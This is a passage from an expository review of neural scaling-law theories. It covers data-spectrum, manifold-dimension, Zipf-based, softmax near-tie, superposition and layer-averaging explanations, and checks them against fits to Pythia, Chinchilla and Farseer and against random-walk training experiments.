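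Hutter also tried other distributions. If there are m equally likely items, the failure rate falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). But if the items' probabilities fall exponentially, the failure rate falls as 1/n, which is a power law. So even in Hutter's model, a power-law learning curve doesn't require power-law data, although Hutter calls an exponent of 1 uninteresting because observed exponents are much smaller. Most models with a fixed, finite number of parameters also produce an exponent of 1 once they have plenty of data, if the loss is −ln(p).

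The power law fitted the learner's curve reasonably well on the first 20,469 words of a real book, but the curve eventually fell faster than the power law because a finite sample contains a limited number of different words. Hutter calls the learner a totally unrealistic model of deep learning. It can't generalise, so knowing the answer for "cat" doesn't help it with "cats". Hutter still believes it captures a true reason why loss scales with data.

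### The spectrum of the data

The next group of theories uses a list of the ways in which the data vary instead of a list of items. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 points. Neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, so the numbers vary together. Statisticians can combine them into new, uncorrelated numbers, one of which might roughly measure overall brightness, and rank these by how much they vary from image to image. The ranked variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the table of how each pair of the original numbers varies together), and the ranked list is called the spectrum.

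In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) plotted the eigenvalue spectra of CIFAR-10 and of Wikipedia articles. Both spectra follow an approximate power law from about the tenth eigenvalue, over a few orders of magnitude, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−(a+1)). They converted the articles to numbers with the embedding from GPT-2, an early language model, so the text spectrum depends on the embedding as well as the text.

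A linear model that has learned the first n combinations has an error proportional to the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which again falls as n^(−a). Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) show in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that the parameter and data exponents both equal a in this setting. The data exponent is larger than in the skills theory because a linear model's learning doesn't depend on a rare item appearing in the data. Each example gives an equation involving all the combinations, so D examples can determine the values of about D of them.

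Maloney and colleagues extended this to a random feature model, which passes the data through a layer of fixed random weights and a simple nonlinear function, and trains only the final, linear step. The nonlinear function lets added features extend the power law, so the loss keeps falling as the model grows. Without it, the extra layer can't add any useful eigenvalues beyond the original 3,072. Maloney and colleagues summarize this as "power-law in, power-law out". The layer does change the exponent slightly, so the eigenvalues and the loss both fall a little more slowly. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out in more detail how the eigenvalues decay after such random layers.

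In their model, data with no correlations gave no scaling law, but an approximate power law in the spectrum was enough to produce one. They remark that it makes no difference whether the spectrum really comes from a power law or a lognormal. This removes the need for a statistical test that Clauset and colleagues found almost impossible to pass, but it also means a loss curve can't show which of the two the data follow.

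Their model also makes a prediction that could fail. Its data come from a large but finite number of hidden features, and the power law should end once the number of parameters or training examples exceeds that number. They had seen no sign of this in language models. Nobody knows how many hidden features English has, so the theory can't yet predict where that end would come.

Bahri and colleagues tested how changes in the data affect the data exponent for image classifiers. Adding random noise to the images changed the exponent considerably. Merging the 100 categories of a similar collection, CIFAR-100, into fewer, broader ones made no visible difference. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on how they are categorized. Bahri and colleagues also derived a regime in which the exponent is 1 regardless of the data, for example when a small model has far more examples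 than parameters and its loss is approaching the lowest it can reach.

### Dimension in place of frequency

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from geometry and does not require a ranked list. Each photograph of a turning wheel contains thousands of numbers, but the photographs differ only in the wheel's angle, so they lie along a curve in the space of all possible photographs. In general, data may lie on a surface with d dimensions, called the data manifold, where d is much smaller than the number of values in each input.

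Suppose that a model divides this surface into N small cells and fits a flat approximation to the true function in each. The side of a cell is proportional to N^(−1/d). For a smooth function, the error of a flat approximation grows with the square of the side, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The loss is then proportional to the fourth power of the side, which gives

excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

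Halving the side of each cell cuts the loss by a factor of 16. This takes four times as many cells in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 40. The argument gives only an upper limit on the loss, so 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, which can be larger if the true function is unusually simple.

The theory did well in controlled tests. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, and estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained networks. The exponents were close to 4/d. When they added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher, the exponent depended on the larger of the two dimensions rather than their sum, as the theory predicted.

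The results for language were less encouraging. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but in GPT-2 they measured more than 90. The theory allows this because the exponent may exceed 4/d, but they had hoped for a closer match. Correcting for irreducible loss widens the gap, since Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of only about 12. Their method also tends to underestimate large dimensions, so the true dimension could be well above 90, and the lower bound it sets on the exponent would then be too low to be informative.

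Bahri and colleagues connect the geometry of the data to the spectrum. If the relevant functions are smooth and the data have d dimensions, the eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as a certain power law, and they typically fall at about that rate. The power law in the spectrum may therefore come from smoothness and dimension, even if the data contain nothing like Zipf's law.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive both the skills theory and the geometric one from a single random process. Every possible input is a point on a grid with many dimensions. Neighbouring points are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both, which happens with probability p. At low p, the linked groups are small. Above a critical value, one group spreads across the whole grid, and learning it is like approximating a function on a manifold. At the critical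 value, there are groups of every size, and the group at rank k has a size proportional to k^(−2). Each group then acts as a skill, with a = 1.

Brill's model is one of the few attempts to explain why skills should follow a power law, but a = 1 implies a data exponent of 1/2 when the skills are easy to learn, which is higher than either Chinchilla fit. The model also produces an unbroken power law only when p is at its critical value, much as Ferrer i Cancho and Solé's model of word frequencies produced one only when λ was near 0.41. Brill gives no independent measurement of p for text.

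### From Zipf's law to the loss curve

Words, unlike skills, can be counted directly. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2026) derives the scaling of loss from Zipf's law in three steps.

The first step is to show that if a word's frequency is proportional to rank^(−1/v), with v below 1, then the number of distinct words in a text of t words grows as t^v, which is Heaps' law. The proof assumes that the text's statistics stay the same throughout and that occurrences of the same word don't cluster too strongly.

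The second step goes from vocabulary to entropy. Hilberg's hypothesis is that the entropy of the first t words is h·t plus an extra amount that grows as t^v, where h is the unavoidable uncertainty per word. To derive this, Dębowski assumes that every new word comes with something new to learn. The simplest case is an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a number, drawn according to Zipf's law, and a 0 or 1, chosen once for that number by a coin flip. Someone who sees the number 417 for the first time can't know whether a 0 or a 1 will follow, but they know every time after that.

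The third step turns the extra entropy into loss. If the total extra entropy from these facts grows as t^v, the extra loss per word after t words is proportional to t^(v−1), so no model can have a data exponent above 1 − v. If each parameter can store only a limited number of bits, N parameters can hold about as much as there is to learn from N^(1/v) words, so the parameter exponent can be at most 1/v − 1. The third step holds for almost any source, as long as the extra entropy keeps growing at this rate throughout the text.

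Writing the Zipf exponent 1/v as a + 1 turns these limits into a/(a+1) and a, which are the exponents from the skills theory. Dębowski's facts do the same job as Michaud's skills:

| Account | Assumption about the data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Skill frequencies fall as k^(−(a+1)) | a | a/(a+1) |
| Hutter | Item frequencies fall as k^(−(a+1)) | Not covered | a/(a+1) |
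| Bahri and colleagues | Eigenvalues fall as k^(−(a+1)) | a | a |
| Sharma and Kaplan | Smooth function in d dimensions | About 4/d | Not derived |
| Dębowski | Word frequencies fall as k^(−1/v), with a new fact for each word | At most 1/v − 1 | At most 1 − v |

Estimates based on a text-compression program put v at about 0.8 in a wide range of languages. The exponents should then be at most 0.25 for parameters and 0.2 for data. Kaplan and colleagues' values are below these limits, but the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37 are well above them. One possible reason is that the estimate of v is too high. A compression program is a much weaker learner than a large language model, and if it learns the patterns in a text slowly, it will overestimate v.

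Dębowski points out that a model that reached both limits would have a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse. Dębowski suggests that larger models may store fewer bits in each parameter, which would make the number of parameters a poor measure of how much a model can hold.

The derivation's second step depends on more than word counts. The text typed by Miller's monkey approximately follows Zipf's law, and its vocabulary grows as a power of text length, but its words carry no facts. Each word is drawn independently, and Dębowski notes that Hilberg's hypothesis fails for such sources. So Zipf's law doesn't imply a neural scaling law unless the words also carry information that takes a long time to learn.

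### Two learners reading random typing

Miller's monkey can still produce a slow power law in a learner that wrongly treats the monkey's text as words to memorize. The learner remembers every word it has seen and makes an error whenever the next word is new. If we apply Hutter's formula to the monkey's words, Miller's exponent of 1.06 corresponds to a = 0.061, so the error rate should fall as n^(−0.061/1.061), or about n^(−0.057).

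The exponent can also be calculated from the keyboard. Each extra letter makes a word 31.7 times rarer, so the learner needs 31.7 times as much text to learn words one letter longer. Even longer words remain unfamiliar, and they account for 82% of the previous errors. The error rate is therefore multiplied by 0.82 each time the text becomes 31.7 times as long, which gives an exponent of ln(1/0.82)/ln 31.7, or 0.057. The steps in Miller's word frequencies make the curve ripple by only a percent or two.

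A second learner models the text one character at a time. It has a built-in rule that the monkey never hits the space bar twice in a row, and it estimates the probability of a space after a letter and the probability of each letter. The 26 letter probabilities add up to 1, so only 25 are free, and the probability of a space brings the total to 26. In standard statistical theory, each free probability adds about 1/(2n) nats per character to the loss after n characters, so the excess loss is about 13/n.

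| n | Chance that the next word is new, after n words | Excess loss of the character learner, after n characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79% | 0.013 nats |
| 1 million | 53% | 0.000013 nats |
| 1 billion | 36% | 0.000000013 nats |

The columns' different units don't explain the difference in their exponents. The monkey's average word, including its space, is 6.6 characters long, so converting words to characters multiplies n by a constant, which doesn't change the exponent. Hutter also shows that the memorising learner's exponent stays the same under most other measures of loss.

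The same text thus gives an exponent of 0.057 for the first learner and 1 for the second. There are only 26 numbers to learn, and the second learner soon learns them all. The first learner will keep improving slowly forever, and a researcher who saw only its curve might wrongly conclude that the text contained an endless supply of ever rarer things to learn. A slow power law can come from a mismatch between the learner and the source, because the curve depends on both.

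The figure of 0.057 is close to some early published exponents, but this proves nothing about language models. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050 for compute and 0.076 for parameters, and Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06 for training steps in Pythia models. The 0.057 comes from Miller's choice of 26 letters and an 18% chance of a space. A two-letter keyboard would give 0.22 and a thousand-letter keyboard 0.028. The early exponents are also too low, because they come from fits without an irreducible loss. Unlike a language model, the first learner can neither read tokens in context nor generalise from one to another.

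*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) uses more realistic artificial data, in which rules replace each high-level feature with a group of lower-level ones, over several levels, much as a grammar expands a sentence into phrases and words. In one version, the rules' frequencies follow Zipf's law. When a network learns to classify these data, its error eventually falls as a power law with Hutter's exponent, a/(a+1). When it learns to predict the next token, the loss follows a power law even if all the rules are equally common, and Zipf's law changes the details of the curve but not its eventual exponent. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so if their data resemble these, the rule frequencies don't affect the eventual exponent of their loss.

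### Do scaling laws belong to the data?

A stronger claim than any of these derivations is that scaling laws mainly reflect the data, and that any sufficiently capable model would show the same law. On this view, natural data contain detail at every level. A larger model or a longer training run learns finer detail, and the loss curve shows how much each further level reduces the loss. Architecture would then mainly affect how much a model of a given size can learn.

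Some evidence is consistent with these theories. Sharma and Kaplan point out that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, have similar exponents on text over a large range of sizes. Noise in the images changes the exponent for image classifiers. Maloney and colleagues cite an experiment in which careful selection of training examples turned a power law in data size into an exponential decline, so changing the data alone can change the form of the curve.

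Natural data could plausibly have this structure because topics divide into subtopics, and subtopics into finer ones. The number of distinctions may therefore grow exponentially from level to level while the frequency of each falls exponentially. The same two exponentials produce the power law in Miller's example of a monkey typing at random. They make it unsurprising that power laws appear in so many kinds of data, so we can infer little about what is in a particular data set from its power law.

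The claim is too strong if it means that the data alone fix the exponent. The optimiser changes the exponent in the skills theory, a random layer changes it in the spectral theory, and the two learners trained on the monkey's text have quite different exponents. A defender could answer that a learner which memorises random words isn't capable enough, and that the character learner shows what the text contains. This is a fair reply for random typing, where the source is known exactly. For English, nobody knows how an ideal learner's loss would fall, so we can't yet tell whether a transformer's exponent is the ideal one or partly a result of how transformers learn.

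Testing the claim requires measuring the structure of the data without using the loss curve. Researchers can do this for the spectrum of a set of images, but they haven't so far done it for the list of skills, because Michaud and colleagues extracted that list from a trained model, with a large margin of error.

### What the spectrum leaves out

If the spectral account is right, a power-law loss curve shows very little about what a model has learned. The spectrum comes from the covariance matrix, which describes only how pairs of numbers vary together. Maloney and colleagues generated their artificial data from a Gaussian distribution, which has no structure beyond those pairwise relations, and random features that didn't adapt to the data were enough to produce the scaling law. The data contained no grammar or arithmetic to learn. A smooth decline in loss is therefore not evidence that a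 model has learned either, just as Berman argued that Zipf-like output isn't evidence of grammar.

The result shows that pairwise relations would be enough for a power law in a simplified model, but not that language models learn only pairwise relations. Miller's mistake in 1965 was to conclude that because a mechanism was enough to produce a power law, nothing else was involved. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones, so what a network learns affects the exponent even if a power law would have appeared anyway.

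The level of the loss is also more informative than the shape of the curve. A model can't keep approaching the entropy of real English without learning what makes English predictable, including grammar and many facts. A model trained on Gaussian data could follow a curve of the same shape and learn none of this. Researchers have to test separately for the abilities a language model has gained.

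## Theories that need no power law in the data

Hutter's memorising learner can produce a power law from data that contain none, but its exponent is then 1, about three times the exponents for data in the Chinchilla fits. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues have since proposed three generic mechanisms, one each for training time, network width and network depth. These mechanisms explain power-law loss without a power law in the data, and their exponents are much closer to the fitted values.

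### Training time and near ties

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If there are only two possible tokens, a logit gap of 4.6 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 99%, and a gap of 9.2 gives it 99.99%. A model therefore needs large logits to match a sharply peaked distribution, in which one token has nearly all the probability, and large logits take a long time to build up.

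In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer network to copy a fixed network of the same shape. They varied the spread of the fixed network's logits from about 0.6 to 600. With a small spread, loss fell quickly, much like an exponential. With a large spread, it fell as a power law in training time with an exponent of about 1/3.

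A simplified case shows where the 1/3 comes from. Suppose that the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to multiply its logits by a growing factor β, and that only the two leading tokens matter. If their logits differ by g when β = 1, the loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−βg)). Once β is large, this is practically zero unless g is less than about 1/β, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from near ties. If r is the probability density of gaps near zero, the average loss is

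L ≈ π²r/(12β)

Training raises β at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/β². So β³ grows in proportion to training time τ, β grows as τ^(1/3), and loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Doubling β halves the loss but takes eight times as much training.

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. If the learning rate and batch size are constant and the model sees each text only once, τ is proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is 1/3 too.

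Liu and colleagues derived the exponent for targets that are peaked but not certain. Their result holds only while the model's logits are large but still much smaller than the target's. In a numerical check, loss fell as β^(−1.15) and its slope as β^(−2.26), compared with exponents of −1 and −2 in the theory. The measured exponents would give a time exponent of 0.35.

The derivation does assume that near ties occur in the data. If the density of gaps fell to zero in proportion to g, the same steps would give an exponent of 1/2. If no gap were smaller than some minimum, the exponent would be 1. We can therefore infer a little about the data from an exponent of 1/3, but nothing that wouldn't also be true of most large and varied data sets.

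The exponent stayed at about 1/3 when Liu and colleagues gave the toy data a power-law structure, added layers, or trained another network to recognise handwritten digits. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, the logits almost stopped growing, but the loss still fell with an exponent of 1/3. The researchers think the weights were rotating towards the right direction instead of growing, but they couldn't solve that case. So the exponent appeared even where their derivation didn't apply, which is a reason not to infer the mechanism from the exponent.

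Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, solved a similar model that includes both the rotation and the noise from training on small batches. Loss again falls with an exponent of 1/3, and so does the share of wrong answers, although the second result depends on the noise. Measured in steps, both exponents change with the learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps, they become 1/6 for loss and 5/12 for wrong answers. Kühn and colleagues also note that Biehl and Riegler found an error exponent of 1/3 in 1994 for the perceptron, a simple classifier with no softmax.

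### More features than dimensions

A network of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, or a direction in m dimensions. Only m directions can all be at right angles to one another. Language models represent tens of thousands of tokens with widths of at most a few thousand, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

In a plane, for example, each pair among three evenly spaced arrows of length 1 has an overlap of −0.5, so a signal along one arrow also registers on the other two. When many arrows share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. If loss depends on the square of this interference, the loss should fall as 1/m.

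Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a toy model that compresses a list of features into m numbers and reconstructs the list. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition, and tried feature frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly, and as a power law across 10,240 features. Under weak superposition, the model represented only the most common features, and loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. Under strong superposition, loss fell roughly as 1/m in all three cases.

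Feature frequencies still affect how loss scales in some conditions. Suppose they fall as rank^(−α), with α above 1. Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features left out, so its exponent is α − 1, as in the skills theory. Under strong superposition, only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly at right angles, and rarer features overlap more. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), which depends on α only when α exceeds 1.5. They did not derive this rule. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds a critical width in this kind of model. Above it, the model represents every feature and loss falls as 1/width. Below it, loss depends only weakly on width, and the statistics of the data determine how.

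Liu and colleagues fitted four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and got a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also found that the squared overlaps between token directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m. The overlap result is weak evidence, because directions chosen at random have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so an untrained network would pass the same test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that these measurements "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". It suggests testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when researchers change the width or the feature statistics.

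### Similar layers

A network's depth is its number of layers. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) consider three ways a language model might use its layers. Each layer might handle a higher level of abstraction than the one before. The layers might be small steps along a smooth path from input to output. Or they might all make roughly the same correction, with errors that partly cancel.

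If ℓ layers have independent errors of similar size and the network averages them, the variance of the average error is proportional to 1/ℓ. Loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss is also proportional to 1/ℓ. If the layers instead act as steps along a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their sum is about ℓ^(−3/2), and squaring it gives an excess loss proportional to 1/ℓ³.

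In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the internal representation by similar, small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. This counts against the idea that layers handle separate levels of abstraction, because simple inputs should then need fewer layers. Successive changes also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which counts against the idea that the representation follows a smooth path through the layers.

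Liu and colleagues then trained toy networks to imitate a network with 128 layers. The depth exponent was close to 1 when those 128 layers all differed. When the layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent was about 1 early in training and rose to 3 with enough training. It stayed near 1 much longer if the targets were sharply peaked. A depth exponent of 1 could therefore come from averaging or from a smooth path that the network hasn't finished learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously rule out other mechanisms.

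*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the depth exponent to attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. The networks had to find the two most relevant examples in a context and average their labels. With softmax attention, loss fell towards a floor roughly as 1/depth, whatever the spectrum of the data. Networks with linear attention, which can't concentrate on particular tokens, stopped improving after one or two layers. On an easier task, the linear networks kept improving, but with exponents that depended on the spectrum. So whether an exponent reflects the data can depend on the architecture. The main softmax network is designed to average its layers' predictions, which makes 1/depth less surprising, though Peng and colleagues report similar signs in more realistic versions.

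### Combining the three terms

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put the mechanisms into one formula:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the width and depth terms add up to c_m/m + 12c_ℓm²/N, which is smallest when m³ = c_m·N/(24c_ℓ). The best width and depth therefore both grow as N^(1/3). The two terms then fall as N^(−1/3), so the parameter exponent is 1/3.

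If training time is proportional to data, the formula becomes

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3)

At a fixed compute of about 6ND, the loss is lowest when the data and size terms are equal, so N and D should both grow as the square root of compute. The excess loss then falls as compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute. At this optimum, half of the excess loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

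### Fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

For their main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients and the irreducible loss. Those fits show that the predicted formula describes the data well, but not that the data favour its exponents over others. The fits with free exponents are a better test:

| Models | Left out | Time or data exponent | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Parameter exponent |
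|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | – | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pythia | First one or two of 13 checkpoints per model | 0.31 to 0.37 in four models | Fixed at 1 | Fixed at 1 | Not fitted |
| Chinchilla | 10 of 245 runs, those with the least data | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | Fixed at 1/3 |
| Farseer | 80 of 404 runs, those with the highest loss | 0.349 ± 0.009 | Can't be separated from depth | Can't be separated from width | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

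The Pythia models give the most direct test of the time exponent, because their developers published checkpoints throughout training and the learning rate at every step is known. After Liu and Gore subtracted a separately fitted floor from each model's loss, the curves for all eight model sizes fell onto roughly the same line. But Michaud and colleagues had found much smaller exponents for training steps in the same family. Most of that difference probably comes from the floor, so the result depends heavily on estimating the floor correctly. Each model's checkpoints also aren't independent, because they come from a single run.

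Hoffmann and colleagues published a data exponent of 0.28 for Chinchilla, and Besiroglu and colleagues published 0.37. These values lie on either side of 1/3, and Liu and Gore count both as close to their prediction. But both come from the same set of runs, so they aren't independent confirmations. The depth paper by Liu and colleagues fitted around 200 of these runs and got a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, against 0.34 ± 0.01 from the 235 runs that Liu and Gore kept. The gap is several times the stated errors, so the choice of runs probably adds uncertainty that those errors don't include.

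Excluding poorly trained runs is reasonable because the theory describes only late training. But Liu and Gore chose the cut-off by trying several and keeping the one that gave the smallest standard errors with the exponents fixed. Runs that fit poorly increase those errors, so this rule tends to remove evidence against the formula. Even after the exclusions, the parameter exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors below 1/3.

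The width and depth terms are less well tested than the time term. For Pythia, Liu and Gore left out the two smallest models, so they had six points to fit three constants. In Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects. Chinchilla has more variety, but its depth term is small. The estimated depth exponent, 0.97 ± 0.20, is precise enough to rule out 3 but not 0.7. A network's shape also has little effect on its loss. With the fitted Chinchilla coefficients, the best width is 64 times the depth, and ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the excess loss by less than 5%.

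### Which softmax?

A transformer applies softmax in its output layer and in every attention head, where it sets how much weight each earlier token gets. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) studies a toy model with one softmax in the middle and another at the end. Loss eventually fell with an exponent of 1/3 if either softmax had to learn a peaked distribution, and could fall much faster if neither did. When the middle softmax was what slowed training, its logits kept growing as τ^(1/3) after the output logits had levelled off.

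They used this to look for the bottleneck in real models. In the largest Pythia model, late in training, logits grew at about the predicted rate in some attention heads but not in the output layer. Near ties, which the theory also requires, were present in both places.

They then trained a small Pythia model to match another model's logits using squared error, which removes the output softmax from training. The output logits levelled off, as expected. Some attention logits kept growing at about the predicted rate, and the end of the loss curve still had an exponent of about 1/3.

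This is better evidence than another close fit, because the experiment removed one suspected cause and the curve remained. It also corrects the earlier paper on time scaling, which located the bottleneck in the output layer and attributed the levelling-off of its logits to rotation. Both versions predict the same loss curve, so fitting losses cannot distinguish them. However, the experiment tested only one small model and did not remove the softmax in attention, which is now the main suspected cause.

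### What a shared exponent can identify

Liu and Gore propose that today's language models belong to a universality class, in which changes to the data or the architecture alter the coefficients but not the exponents. The term comes from statistical physics, where, as Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) explain in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, it describes systems that have the same power-law exponents near a critical point. A fluid and a magnet can belong to the same class, so a physicist can't tell them apart by the exponent alone.

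If the hypothesis is right, models trained on novels and on computer code would both have a time exponent of 1/3, so measuring 1/3 would give a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two kinds of data. The exponent could identify a class of processes, such as a softmax learning peaked distributions, but not the structure of the text. Researchers would have to look for that structure in the coefficients and the irreducible loss. If the scaling law were instead inherited from a power law in the data, the exponent would be a measurement of the data.

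The two kinds of explanation can also operate together. Kühn and colleagues consider a learner with many sub-tasks whose frequencies fall as rank^(−ν). Its total error falls with an exponent of 1/3 or 1 − 1/ν, whichever is smaller. The second value is Hutter's data exponent in different notation. From an exponent of 1/3, one could then infer only that ν is at least 1.5, while a smaller exponent would be enough to calculate ν. If the sub-tasks were distributed like words, with ν close to 1, the exponent would be close to zero. But if a model can represent only the most common sub-tasks, its error approaches its floor with an exponent of 1/3 whatever ν is, and Kühn and colleagues suggest that Pythia may be such a model.

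Outside language modelling, some evidence suggests that exponents depend on the data. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) compared nine methods on eight spreadsheet-style data sets. Within seven of them, giving every method the same exponent barely worsened the fit. Between data sets, the exponents ranged from 0.006 for delivery times to 0.184 for weather.

Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that the power-law spectra inside trained networks don't come only from the data, because different architectures trained on the same data don't have similar spectra. They also show that structure in a network can produce a power-law spectrum even if the entries of its matrices have no power-law distribution. The power law that Maloney and colleagues found in Wikipedia may therefore come partly from GPT-2's embedding.

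Liu and Gore contrast their theory with the mainstream view that models learn frequent or important features first and so inherit a power law from the data. They object that nobody has firmly connected that view's simplified models to real training, but suggest that both views may be right at different stages. Early in training, the model's predictions are fairly flat and the softmax is nearly linear, so the data would set the exponent. They cite Cagnetta and others, who used the statistics of language to calculate an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which agrees with early training. Later the predictions become peaked, and the exponent rises to about 1/3. Liu and Gore add that other universality classes may exist, and cite *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) as preliminary evidence.

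This reconciliation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because anyone who finds a different exponent could attribute it to early training or to another class. The theory does give a rough boundary between the stages, based on the spread of the logits, but the calculation assumes that logits are independent and follow a bell curve, which may not be true in real models.

### Miller's objection again

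Matching an exponent of 1/3 is still only matching a curve, so this evidence has the weakness that Miller exposed in Zipf's argument. The softmax theory does have the advantage that its exponent is fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inherited theory makes every data exponent from 0 to 1 equally likely, while the softmax theory gives a 90% chance of a value between 0.31 and 0.37. A measurement in that range would multiply the odds in favour of the softmax theory by 15.

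The real factor should be smaller, because researchers had seen exponents near 1/3 before anyone offered this explanation. Liu and colleagues themselves cite values of 0.30 and 0.36 that Hestness and others published in 2017. Miller's monkey also gave roughly the right exponent, even though it was the wrong model of a book.

Several rival theories can also produce an exponent of 1/3. Hutter's learner has a data exponent of 1/3 if item frequencies fall as rank^(−1.5), and Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives a parameter exponent of 1/3 for data with 12 dimensions. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) makes the general point that similar learning curves can come from too little data, too limited a representation or unfinished training.

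The generic mechanisms are still more plausible than random typing was, because language models do use softmax and their token representations do overlap, whereas people do not write by typing at random. The theories also make testable predictions about logits and layers. After one such measurement, the suspected bottleneck is now attention rather than the output layer. Another test would be to keep the network the same and train it on targets with progressively fewer near ties. If the near-tie explanation is right, the time exponent should rise from 1/3 towards 1.

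## Experiments that test the proposed mechanisms

The theories in the last two sections predict different results when researchers change the data. If loss inherits its power law from the data, data without a power law should give a curve with a different shape, and data with a different power law should give a different exponent. If the mechanism is generic, neither change should matter much. Researchers have tried both kinds of change, and one group has predicted the exponent for real text from measurements of the text.

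### Random walks on a random graph

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on data that contain no power law. They generated the data from an Erdős–Rényi graph, a set of points, or nodes, in which each pair has the same small probability of being linked. The graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, so a typical node had about 13 neighbours. A random walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. Each node is a token, and the sequence of visited nodes is the text.

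All nodes appear about equally often, each step goes to one of about 13 equally likely neighbours, and correlations between steps decay exponentially. The next node depends only on the current one, so there is nothing like grammar to learn. An ideal predictor would have a loss of about 2.6 nats, roughly the logarithm of the number of neighbours.

Power laws still fitted the loss curves well, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential decline towards a floor had about 7 times the mean squared error of a power law on the parameter curves and 24 times on the data curves. The ratio of 24 is below the range of 50 to 100 that Barkeshli and colleagues give for all their data curves. That range is too narrow, because the average errors they report for each experiment imply ratios from about 6 to almost 400. The ratio of 6 comes from a set of runs on real text,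 so by this test the loss curves for some real text look less like power laws than those for the random walks do.

The obvious way to learn such a text is to count how often each node follows every other node. The table of probabilities has 106,584 entries, one for each direction of each link. The entries for each node must add up to 1, which leaves 98,392 free. Each free probability adds about 1/(2D) nats to the loss after D tokens, as it did for the character learner that read the monkey's text. Counting therefore has an excess loss of about 49,000/D, which is a data exponent of 1. The transformers learned more slowly. Doubling the data reduces their excess loss to 59% of its previous value, compared with 50% for counting.

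A learner that assumed all neighbours were equally likely could outperform the counter. It would need to see each link only once, and the chance that a given link hasn't appeared yet falls exponentially with the length of the text. The same walks can therefore produce an exponential curve or a power law with an exponent of 1 or 0.75, depending on the learner.

A two-layer network of width 128, the narrowest in these experiments, has about 1.4 million parameters, some 15 times the number of free probabilities, so lack of storage doesn't explain why small networks did worse. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that larger networks are easier to train, since they reach a given loss in fewer steps, but they don't derive either exponent. They also point out that power laws might develop inside the network during training even if the data have none. In that case, something like the inherited explanation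 could still be right.

They repeated the experiment on other graphs, including a scale-free one, in which the number of links per node follows a power law:

| Graph | Power law in the data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 links | No | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 links | No | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 8,192 nodes, 49,131 links, scale-free | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
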